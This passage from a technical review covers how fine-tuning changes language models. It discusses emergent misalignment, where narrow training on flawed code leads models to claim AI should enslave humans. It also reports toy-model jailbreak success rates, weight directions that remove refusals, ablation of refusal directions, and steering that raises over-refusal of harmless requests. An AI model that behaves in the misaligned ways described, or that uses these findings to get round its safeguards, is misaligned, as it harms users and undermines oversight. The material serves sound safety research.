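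When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, so that more changes were large enough to alter the stored weights, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), who found that the sparsity mostly vanishes in the more precise float32 format, with no gain in performance. Much of the sparsity therefore comes from the limited precision of the stored weights.

Rounding doesn't explain where the visible changes fall. In one block of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, five runs with different data and algorithms changed many of the same weights. The overlap was 0.55 to 0.60, where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. The changes also tended to fall outside the principal weights, the entries that contribute most to a matrix's strongest rank-one components. SFT, by contrast, tended to change these weights.

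Principal weights tend to be large, so rounding could explain some of the apparent avoidance of them. A training experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives better evidence. When they trained only small, non-principal weights, the run closely followed full reinforcement learning, but training only the principal weights gave the worst results. Reinforcement learning also rotated the matrices' strongest directions less than SFT did.

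This suggests that reinforcement learning leaves the main structure of the base model in place, though it may still learn features. In the two-product model, the strong direction trained lazily and the weak one needed feature learning, so a run that updates weak directions could be in either regime. The close match between DeepScaleR and its linear approximation is more direct evidence that its features changed little.

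### A rank-one change that creates a feature

Low rank does not limit how new a feature can be, as a small example shows. A layer has two inputs, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and three units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first two units copy the inputs. The third has zero weights and a bias of −1, so it always outputs ReLU(−1) = 0.

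Now set the third unit's weights to (1, 1). As a matrix, the change is the column (0, 0, 1) times the row (1, 1), so it has rank one, and it alters two of the six weights. The unit now computes

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| Inputs | Third unit before | Linear prediction | Third unit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The unit now detects when both inputs are on. No weighted sum of the old units could do this, because in any such sum, with or without a constant, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). For the detector, those totals are 1 and 0.

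The linear approximation captures none of the change. At the starting weights, the unit is switched off for every input, so a slight change in its weights has no effect and its gradient is zero. In the linearised layer, the unit therefore stays at zero however far the weights move.

For the same reason, gradient descent could not make this change from these starting weights. If the unit's weights began at 0.6 each, the unit would output 0.2 when both inputs were on, and training could raise this to 1. But the update would then be amplifying a faint feature that the layer already had. The distinction between amplifying a feature and creating one also matters in the debate about a real case in which small updates had wide effects.

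### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The tuned model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of safety tuning because the models usually still refused openly harmful requests.

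The update can be very small. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, cite experiments by Turner, Soligo and others in which a single rank-one adapter produced the effect. In one model, smaller updates even spread it further. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the flawed code at four ranks:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Narrow code insecurity |
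|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

In separate runs with the instruction-tuned version, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after rank-32 LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn the narrow task, so it uses a broad tendency the model already has, while full fine-tuning can learn a solution specific to that task.

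The pattern is not general, however. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters produced about 2% misaligned answers or less at every rank. When the training data was bad medical advice instead of flawed code, full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model produced about 22% misaligned answers. The results in the table also come from one run per rank, and the higher-rank adapters fitted the training data better.

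### Is it an old representation made stronger?

The leading explanation is that the model already represents malicious or reckless characters, and that fine-tuning amplifies this representation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to extract 2.1 million candidate features from GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice or flawed code. One, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, had an especially strong effect on misalignment. Adding its direction to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment.

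Wang and colleagues also caused emergent misalignment by rewarding bad answers in reinforcement learning. A reward carries far less information than a written example, so they take this as a sign that training may be drawing on something the model already represents. But they learned their dictionary of features from pre-training text, so it is well suited to finding old features that grew stronger and could miss a feature that fine-tuning built.

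*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the explanation by intervening during training. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical answers attributed to either a reckless or a careful speaker, and used the differences in its activations to find a few shared directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the model before fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing them during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked learning more generally.

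Nadaf also used the gradients from before training to calculate, for each test question, how far the first training step would shift the model towards a misaligned answer. This forecast correlated with the real shift at between 0.77 and 0.80 over 375 steps, as we would expect if training were close to lazy. But it mostly predicted how easily each question's answers shift under any training. When the answers were judged, training on the flawed code had done no more harm than training on the same code with a teaching purpose.

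Because Nadaf started from an instruction-tuned model, the directions he found could have come from post-training. Other evidence points to pre-training. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a base model too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a pre-trained model's activations on the questions alone to predict how aligned its answers would be after narrow fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt moved a misalignment direction between two models that shared only their pre-training. This produced 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions, a real but small effect.

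### Rival explanations

Drake and Eberstadt pushed models away from a harmful direction while fully fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter one. If fine-tuning only amplified that one direction, pushing against it should always help. Their method differed from Nadaf's, which removed several directions completely, but the result suggests that training can produce misalignment in another way.

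Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain emergent misalignment by similarity to the training data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They ran the training and test prompts through each model before fine-tuning and measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the training prompts' average. The tuned models gave more harmful answers to test prompts closer to that average, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship because they averaged prompts in groups and reported the best layer for each model.

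They also compared misalignment directions across datasets. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and flawed code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the flawed-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3%. When Li and colleagues prompted models to act evil, distance from the training data did not consistently predict harm.

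These results count strongly against the idea of a single universal evil persona, but they fit the broader idea that fine-tuning reuses existing representations. The distances come from the model before fine-tuning, so the features it had then largely determine where the harm spreads, as they would under a fixed kernel.

Fine-tuning can also weaken features as well as amplify them. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active in misaligned models, and that turning them back up can restore good behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found both kinds of change in four open models. It also traced the harmful features to web documents about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs made from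 the same content did.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) emphasizes the conflict between the training answers and what the model already represents as true.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, found that the effect depends heavily on minor properties of the data. Its models seemed to recover after training on very few good examples, but most of the apparent recovery came from differences in answer length. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 benign examples fully suppressed misalignment in GPT-4o, and the new result is a reason to repeat their test with answers of matched length.

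The word "misalignment" may also cover several different changes. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could differ widely in which behaviours had worsened. This is easier to explain if fine-tuning draws on several existing features, in proportions that depend on the data, than if it amplifies only one.

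## What does it show that models before and after alignment are connected in weight space?

The rank and sparsity of an update describe the difference between two models' weights, but not how the models in between behave. If θ_A and θ_B are the two sets of weights, the straight line between them consists of the models

θ_λ = (1 − λ) · θ_A + λ · θ_B

where λ runs from 0 to 1. Nobody trained these in-between models, but researchers can test them like any others. If they all work well, training probably stayed within one region of good solutions.

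The usual measure is the loss barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) credits to Frankle and colleagues (2020):

barrier = max over λ of L(θ_λ) − ½ · (L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

L is the loss, and two models have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is close to zero. The definition assumes that both models have about the same loss, which isn't true of a base model and its aligned version when L measures refusals. If the loss fell steadily from 3 to 1 along the line between them, the formula would give a barrier of 1 even though the loss never rose. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by comparing the loss at each point with the weighted average of the two models' losses. Another option is to measure the loss on ordinary text, which both models predict well.

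### Why a shared start matters

The two-weight model f(x) = a · b · x shows how a barrier can arise. If the loss is (ab − 1)², the settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a loss of 0, but their midpoint, (0, 0), has a loss of 1. The two solutions compute the same function, so this barrier comes only from a symmetry in the weights.

Larger networks have many such symmetries. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged, but averaging the original network with the swapped one mixes unrelated units. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that the midpoint between two independently trained networks often has a very high loss, and that reordering one network's units to match the other's can almost remove this loss barrier. Transformers also have continuous symmetries, such as rotations, which *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity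 and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) accounts for when aligning the weights of language models.

Fine-tuning runs avoid most of this problem because they start from the same weights. Suppose pre-training leaves a and b positive, with a loss below 1. Gradient descent with small steps can't make either weight negative, because the weight would have to pass through zero, where the loss is 1, and small steps don't raise the loss. If two runs end at (1.25, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.25), the loss at their midpoint is only about 0.003. The runs also have to end fairly close together for the midpoint loss to be low. For (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4), it is about 12.

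Real networks behave similarly. Frankle and colleagues found that copies of a network that split off after an early period of training can stay linearly connected. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found that networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights stayed in one basin (a region of low loss without barriers), had similar features and lay close together in weight space. The survey *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) reports that networks trained from random weights ended up in different basins and made different mistakes.

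We should therefore expect a base model and its aligned version to be connected. The connection shows that post-training adjusted the base model's solution while staying near it in weight space.

If training is exactly lazy, the model's outputs are linear in its weights, which guarantees a connection when the loss is squared error or cross-entropy. The loss at any point on the straight line between the two models' weights is then at most the weighted average of the losses at the ends. A barrier, where the loss rises above that average, therefore shows that training wasn't exactly lazy, but the lack of a barrier doesn't prove that it was lazy.

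### Connected models can use different cues

Lubana and colleagues studied whether connected networks solve a task in the same way. They call two networks mechanistically similar if both keep their accuracy under the same changes to the input. For example, a network that recognises objects by shape should stay accurate when the background changes, while one that relies on the background should not.

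They trained image classifiers on photographs with a small added box whose position indicated the right answer, then fine-tuned them on photographs without the box. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, the fine-tuned network ignored the box, and there was a loss barrier between it and the original.

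In a related test, 60% of the pre-training images had the box, and fine-tuning used 2,500 images without it. After fine-tuning at a medium learning rate, the network classified 75.7% of box-free images correctly, but it still relied on the box when one was present. Accuracy fell to 23.6% when the box was in a random position. When the photograph was replaced but the box stayed in place, the network gave the answer indicated by the box 83.4% of the time.

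Lubana and colleagues then trained networks to have a barrier between their new and old weights and to have similar internal representations with and without the box. Accuracy was 74.1% without the box and 73.4% with the box in a random position. The second objective directly rewards ignoring the box, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the barrier.

From these experiments, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two solutions with a barrier between them, after accounting for symmetries, must use different mechanisms. They acknowledge that solutions without a barrier between them can also use different mechanisms. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both equal the right answer in every training example, the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits the data perfectly with weights (1, 0), (0, 1), or any point between them. Yet the model with weights (1, 0) uses only x₁, while the one with weights (0, 1) uses only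 x₂.

A connected path can also lead to a new feature. In the earlier example of a rank-one change, moving a unit's weights from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with a bias of −1, made it detect when two inputs were both on. Suppose the pre-training data never has both inputs on. The unit then outputs zero on all of that data along the whole line, so the pre-training loss is constant and there is no barrier. When both inputs are on, the unit outputs zero until halfway along the line, and then its output rises to 1, so the final model has a feature that the first one lacked. Harmful requests are similarly rare in ordinary text, so we can learn little from a low loss on ordinary text about how a model recognises them.

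### Along the line to a safety-tuned model

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, tested this kind of line for safety tuning. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each request pairs a task with some text, and certain pairings count as unsafe. They then taught the models to refuse unsafe requests using SFT, DPO or unlearning, which here lowers the probability of the unwanted answer while raising that of the refusal. If W is a weight matrix before safety tuning and ΔW is the change that tuning makes, they tested

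W + α · ΔW

for values of α from 0 to 1.5. An α of 1 gives the safety-tuned model, and larger values extrapolate beyond it.

As α rose, the models' activations for safe and unsafe requests moved further apart. The same happened on the line from Llama-2 7B to its chat version, though that line covers all of Llama-2's post-training, not just its safety tuning.

For the small models tuned with SFT, going past α = 1 also made jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) less successful, with little loss of accuracy on safe requests. SFT had apparently not moved the weights far enough in its own direction to get the full benefit. Extrapolation did not help models tuned with DPO or unlearning in the same way.

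Jain and colleagues also found that models tuned with different safety methods were linearly connected to one another. Moving from the SFT model towards the unlearning model gradually lowered the success rate of jailbreaks. This fits the finding by Neyshabur and colleagues that models fine-tuned from the same starting point stay in the same basin. It also means that models in one basin can differ considerably in safety.

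Behaviour can also change sharply along a line. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) scaled a weight difference that makes Gemma-3-4B refuse more often. When the strength increased from 1.0 to 1.5, refusals rose from 4.2% to 40.2% for harmless health requests and from 3.2% to 34.4% for harmless legal requests. The experiment tested only five strengths, so it doesn't show whether refusals jumped suddenly or rose steeply, but they changed much more over this step than over the previous one.

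As with the reweighting formula, an abrupt change can happen without a new feature. Suppose the logit for starting a refusal, minus the logit for starting an answer, rises steadily from −5 to 5 along the line. If these are the only two options, the probability of a refusal rises from 0.7% to 99.3%, with nearly half of that rise between 40% and 60% of the way along. If the model always picks its most probable token, it switches from answering to refusing exactly halfway.

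### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four safety-tuned open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in random directions. They scaled each direction to the size of the layer's weights, so a step of 0.1 changed every layer by 10% of its own size. They then measured the attack success rate on 80 harmful requests.

Refusals held up well under small changes to the weights, then dropped sharply as the changes grew. Peng and colleagues call the range where refusals survive the "safety basin". They also found a flat, safe region around the chat model on the line between the weights of Llama-2 7B and those of its chat version. They detected refusals by searching for certain phrases, so they sometimes counted a base model as refusing when it had only repeated safety instructions from the prompt.

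Outside the basin, a model can still write fluently. After a random 25% change to its weights, Llama-2 7B Chat solved an arithmetic problem but also answered a harmful request. After an equal change in the opposite direction, it still refused the harmful request but gave a confused response to the arithmetic problem. A 50% change in either direction made its output nonsensical.

The basin also depends partly on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Peng and colleagues scored each basin by how safe a model stayed, on average, under random weight changes of up to 50%. An early version of Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 74.1 out of 100 with its default system prompt and 20.8 without it.

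Peng and colleagues found that scores on knowledge and mathematics questions declined gradually, and concluded that the basin shape was unique to safety. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to how abilities were scored. Peng and colleagues had used the probability of the right answer, which changes smoothly. When Chen, Wei and colleagues generated answers and marked them right or wrong, they found basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge too.

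They don't think thresholds fully explain the shape, because the wording of an answer often changes within the basin while its conclusion stays correct. This is a reasonable objection to explaining the basin by a single token's threshold, but it also means the model's computation can change within the basin while its score stays flat.

Larger models seem to have wider basins. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest (0.5B parameters) had hardly any basin, and the 32B model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's. Peng and colleagues also found a wider safety basin in Llama-2 13B Chat than in the 7B version. It's unclear whether the trend continues above 32B parameters.

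### Why width in random directions offers little protection

Changing a model's weights in a random direction is a weak test of what a specific change would do. In a space of n dimensions, the typical cosine similarity between a random direction and a chosen one is about 1/√n, or roughly 0.00001 for 7 billion weights. Even a large random change therefore barely moves the model along the one direction that might remove its refusals.

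Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, compared two specific directions. The alignment direction is the difference between an aligned model's weights and its base model's. The harmful direction comes from fine-tuning the aligned model on harmful examples. They measured how far each model could move before it stopped being safe:

| Model | Tolerance along the alignment direction | Tolerance along the harmful direction |
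|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 |

The first tolerance is between 13 and 67 times the second, so the basin is much longer in one direction than in the other. Even the longer direction has a limit, since moving far enough backwards along it leads to the base model.

Yang and colleagues argue that movement perpendicular to the alignment direction is what damages safety. They report an average cosine similarity of 0.00063 between the alignment and harmful directions, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, and treat the lower figure as evidence of a special relationship. But these are angles of about 89.96 and 89.51 degrees, so both kinds of direction are almost exactly perpendicular to alignment. Peng and colleagues also found that moderate random changes to the weights leave refusals intact. The damage must therefore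 come from particular perpendicular directions, not from perpendicular movement in general.

Chen, Wei and colleagues searched for the direction in weight space that damages each model most and found that even a short move along it destroyed every ability they tested. They also proved a limit on how much damage a move in any direction can do to a model with random noise added to its weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 on each weight left the average safety score at 0.9 or higher. This noise moves the model a total distance of about 250 across its roughly 7 billion weights. But the theorem guarantees an average score above 0.5 only for additional moves shorter than about 0.004. Changing every weight by one ten-millionth would move the model farther than that.

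The guarantee is a lower bound, so most moves will do far less damage than it allows. Even so, the gap between 250 and 0.004 shows how little a wide basin says about fine-tuning, which follows a chosen direction. Peng and colleagues found that training on harmful examples took Llama-2 7B Chat out of its safety basin, while mixing in safe examples kept it inside. (How the curvature of the loss affects benign fine-tuning is a separate question.)

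### Adding and merging weight differences

Connectivity also helps explain why developers can combine separately trained models. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the task vectors for two skills, a merged model has the weights

θ_base + α · (δ₁ + δ₂)

where α controls the strength of both. When the model is approximately linear in its weights over this distance, the two changes in output simply add up.

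The two-weight model shows when merging works. Starting from a = b = 10, two updates of 0.05 to each weight give a product of 102.01, almost exactly the 102.005 we would get by adding their separate effects. Starting from a = b = 0.1, raising the product by 1 takes an update of 0.905 to each weight. Two such updates give a product of 3.65, while adding their separate effects would give 2.01. Merging therefore works well when both updates are lazy, and can fail badly when they involve feature learning.

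Real models show both additive and non-additive effects. Jain and colleagues made their SFT model more resistant to jailbreaks by adding the weight change from unlearning. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) uses linear mode connectivity to justify blending an instruction-tuned model with one trained to reason at length.

By contrast, *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied parts of an aligned model into its base model and found that adding more aligned blocks sometimes reduced refusals. If the blocks' effects were additive, a block that increased refusals on its own would also increase them when combined with others. This suggests that parts of the aligned model depend on one another, even if the line between the full models has no barrier.

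Reinforcement learning is another difficult case. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu and colleagues merged two SFT models and two RLVR models, each with 7 billion parameters. With every merging method they tried, the merged SFT models were more accurate on grade-school mathematics than the original SFT models were on average, while the merged RLVR models were less accurate than the original RLVR models were on average. This is surprising because Nguyen and colleagues found RLVR to be much closer to linear than SFT.

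Part of the explanation may be that the two RLVR updates were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. Averaging them leaves each at about half strength because they barely reinforce each other. That should reduce the gains from training, though it doesn't explain why methods that avoid simple averaging also failed. The RLVR models also started with higher accuracy, which left less room for improvement. With only one pair of each kind, the experiment is weak evidence about RLVR in general, but it shows that a small or nearly linear update isn't always easy to merge.

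### How to tell a strengthened feature from a new one

To find out whether safety tuning changes features, researchers would have to track the features, along with the loss and the refusal rate, on the line between the two models in weight space. They could first find the directions in the activations that separate harmful from harmless requests before safety tuning. Using the same directions at each point on the line, they would then measure the logit gap between refusing and answering, with the directions left in the activations and with them removed.

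If safety tuning only strengthens old features, removing the directions should eliminate the added refusals at every point, and the starting model's gradients should predict how the logit gap grows. If tuning builds a new feature, refusals should survive the removal, and the gradients might predict little of the change, as with the detector whose starting gradient was zero. Jain and colleagues came close to this test when they measured how activations separate along the line, but either an old feature or a new one could produce a growing separation.

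The test requests should also separate cues, as the misplaced boxes did for images. They could include harmless requests that contain alarming words and harmful requests that don't. Otherwise, a model could switch from reacting to words to recognising intent without its score changing.

Refusals might also survive because the researchers missed some of the old directions. A useful control would be a model trained to refuse whenever a prompt contains a meaningless code, like the one in Yifan Zhou's experiment. The starting model should not already link that code to refusal, so the control would show what the measurements look like when training has to create the link.

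## What changes inside a model that learns to refuse?

To find out whether safety tuning builds features, researchers compare a model's activations before and after tuning. This is easier when they know exactly what makes a request unsafe, as they do in the artificial language that Jain and colleagues used. Each request contains two task symbols and a text of 15 to 25 symbols. Each task symbol stands for a fixed rule that replaces every symbol in the text with another, and the correct answer is the text after both replacements.

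In the artificial language, each request pairs a task with one of two kinds of text, and only certain pairings are unsafe. This mirrors English, where designing a bicycle and telling the history of bombs are harmless, but designing a bomb is not. Of the ten tasks used in safety tuning, two are unsafe with either kind of text, two are safe with either, and six are safe with one kind and unsafe with the other. A list of forbidden symbols would therefore get many requests wrong.

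Safety tuning taught the transformers, which had about three million parameters, to answer unsafe requests with a single "null" symbol that stands in for a refusal. SFT, DPO and unlearning all worked on ordinary requests. The tuned models got at least 98.6% of output symbols right on safe requests and gave the null symbol at least 99.6% of the time on unsafe ones.

### How safety tuning changed the layers

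Safety tuning split the activations into two groups. For each layer, Jain and colleagues computed the average activation for safe requests and for unsafe ones, then scored every request by

τ = (distance to the unsafe average) − (distance to the safe average)

The score is positive for an activation closer to the safe average and negative for one closer to the unsafe average. After tuning, safe and unsafe requests separated clearly in the deeper layers, and more widely under DPO and unlearning than under SFT. The unsafe group also became closer to one-dimensional. In one DPO run, a single direction came to account for about 62% of its variance, compared with 12% for the safe group.

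Some separation is unavoidable, because the last layers have to produce the same answer to every unsafe request. The weights are more informative. If W is a weight matrix near the end of the network and ΔW is the change from safety tuning, the layer responds to an incoming activation a with

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

The extra term ΔWa was close to zero for safe requests and larger for unsafe ones, so the change acts mainly on requests that the model should refuse.

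The extra term also points mostly in directions that W hardly writes to. This alone is weak evidence, because W takes in 192 numbers and puts out 768. It can therefore reach at most a quarter of the output dimensions, and even a random unit vector would have a component of about 0.87 outside them. But Jain and colleagues also trained a control model to follow instructions without any refusals, and a smaller part of its weight change lay outside W's usual outputs.

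Both sides of the debate can cite this result. The change is small, barely affects safe requests and acts along a few directions, which fits reweighting. But the layer now produces a signal for unsafe requests that W could hardly have produced from any input, so it performs a new computation. ΔW responds to certain directions in the incoming activation, so earlier layers must already distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. The result doesn't show whether they did so before safety tuning or learned to during it.

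The tuned models also became less sensitive to small changes in unsafe requests and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones. We would expect this from a model that gives one fixed answer to everything it classifies as unsafe.

To check the findings on real models, Jain and colleagues wrote 500 safe and 500 unsafe short English instructions and compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions. The chat models separated safe from unsafe instructions, but the Llama-2 base model did not. The weight changes in Llama-2 lay largely outside the base model's usual outputs. The Llama-2 comparison covers all of post-training because Meta never released a version with only instruction tuning.

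### Successful jailbreaks resemble safe requests

Jain and colleagues built three kinds of jailbreak into the artificial language. One pairs a safe task with an unsafe one. Another mixes the two kinds of text. The third uses a task symbol that never appeared in safety tuning but has the same meaning as one that did. At the larger of two learning rates, the tuned models carried out these requests with the following accuracy:

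| Safety method | Mixed tasks | Mixed text | Unfamiliar task symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

Successful jailbreaks produced activations closer to those of safe requests, and ΔW barely responded to them. This plausibly explains why they succeed, but the analysis covers only the attacks that worked. If ΔW causes refusals, any request that gets an answer must have failed to trigger it.

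The models could carry out the task under either symbol, but safety tuning had taught them to refuse only under the familiar one. The trigger for refusal was therefore narrower than the ability it was supposed to block.

### Old features that stay in place

The case for reuse starts with evidence that preference training leaves unwanted features in place. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model, by looking at individual neurons. Each neuron has one vector that determines which inputs activate it and another that it adds to the model's activations when active. Some neurons added vectors that made insults and swear words more likely.

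DPO training on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every part of the network, including the toxic neurons, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Small changes to many earlier neurons together shifted the activations away from the region where the toxic neurons switch on. Lee and colleagues confirmed that the model could still produce toxic text by altering seven of the toxic neurons, which brought the score back to 0.458.

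In a follow-up, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) corrected part of this account. They set chosen neurons in four pre-trained models, of up to 8 billion parameters, to their average activity after DPO. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.241, but changing the 256 most toxic neurons lowered it only to 0.488. Across the four models, the most toxic neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect.

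The rest came from slight shifts across all the neurons. Just over half reduced toxicity and the others increased it, with a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the shifts that reduced toxicity, it fell to 0.278 in Llama-3.1-8B and below DPO's level in two of the other models. These reductions are less impressive because the copy left out the shifts that increased toxicity.

The correction changes which neurons matter, but it strengthens the case that DPO reuses existing features. Yang and colleagues found a direction that separates toxic from non-toxic text in each pre-trained model, then used it to adjust neuron activity without any training. In Llama-3.1-8B this matched DPO's toxicity score exactly, though the generated text overlapped less with reference text. The original features were therefore enough to produce most of the behaviour that DPO teaches. However, avoiding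 toxic words is simpler than refusing a request, because the model can continue the same text in politer language.

In the best-known study of refusal, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in chat models depends mainly on one direction in the activations. Adding this direction made a model refuse harmless instructions, and removing it made models stop refusing harmful ones. This shows that a model can represent the decision to refuse in a simple way. It doesn't show that the direction came from pre-training, because a direction created by safety tuning could be just as easy to control.

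Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, generalize the idea of a simple switch. They propose that safety tuning teaches a model that can already fulfil harmful requests to choose between fulfilling and refusing them, and gives it a few standard refusals. To test this, they compared a model's activations for a harmful request alone with those for the same request followed by the start of a refusal or an answer. In safety-tuned models, the activations for the request alone were closer to those for the refusal version throughout the network, while in models without safety tuning they were closer to those for the answer version.

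Li and Kim also removed units from safety-tuned models to see which abilities suffered, and found that only 1.3–1.4% of units mattered for safety alone. This suggests that the mechanism is small, but it isn't evidence that the mechanism existed before tuning. In another experiment, they aligned LLaMA-7B by training only the roughly 20% of its units that seemed to have no function. If those units did nothing before, they must have learned something new. The experiment therefore fits the claim that safety needs few units better than the claim that tuning only selects between existing behaviours.

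Fine-tuning seems to change factual knowledge even less. Zhao, Gong and colleagues cite *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) among the evidence that SFT changes how confident a model is in its answers without changing where it stores facts. That supports the view that fine-tuning reuses existing features for knowledge, but refusal could still require new ones.

### Features found only in the chat model

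Crosscoders offer a broader search for new features, because researchers don't have to choose what to look for. A crosscoder's shared dictionary approximates the two models' activations as

base activation ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(base)

chat activation ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(chat)

Here fⱼ is the activity of feature j on a given text, and dⱼ is its vector in each model. Features whose base-model vectors had shrunk to zero were called chat-only, and early comparisons suggested that chat tuning had created them.

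Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the crosscoder's own training can produce this pattern. To keep descriptions short, the original version charges each feature a penalty of

fⱼ × (length of base vector + length of chat vector)

If a concept is present but weak in the base model, shrinking its base vector to zero may reduce the penalty more than it increases the error. The penalty is also the same for one shared feature as for two separate copies of it, one chat-only and one base-only. If the activity is 1 and each vector has length 1, the shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, and the two copies together also add 2.

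Minder and colleagues tested how often this happens by comparing the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. For each supposedly chat-only feature, they measured how well its chat vector could explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed the test because the base model had them too. Most passed when the researchers used a different crosscoder, which keeps only the most active features and doesn't penalise length.

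Several of the surviving features concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions and another to stereotypes about groups of people, while others respond to false claims by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. To measure the features' effect on the output, Minder and colleagues added sets of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Over the first few tokens of a reply, the half of the features most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap to the real chat model's predictions, compared with 6% for the other half.

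These results make it hard to argue that chat tuning leaves features unchanged, but the chat-only features may not be entirely new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature learned in chat tuning from an old one that now responds to different inputs. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that their dictionary failed to reconstruct also carried slightly more of the difference between the models than the part it captured. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model, which makes features exclusive to one model easier to find but doesn't reveal how training produced them.

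### One direction or several?

The single refusal direction may combine several signals. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse a range of known jailbreaks, which cut the average harmfulness score of its answers from 0.65 to 0.05. At each layer, they then looked for the linear rule that best predicts the new activations from the old ones:

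new activation ≈ M · (old activation) + c

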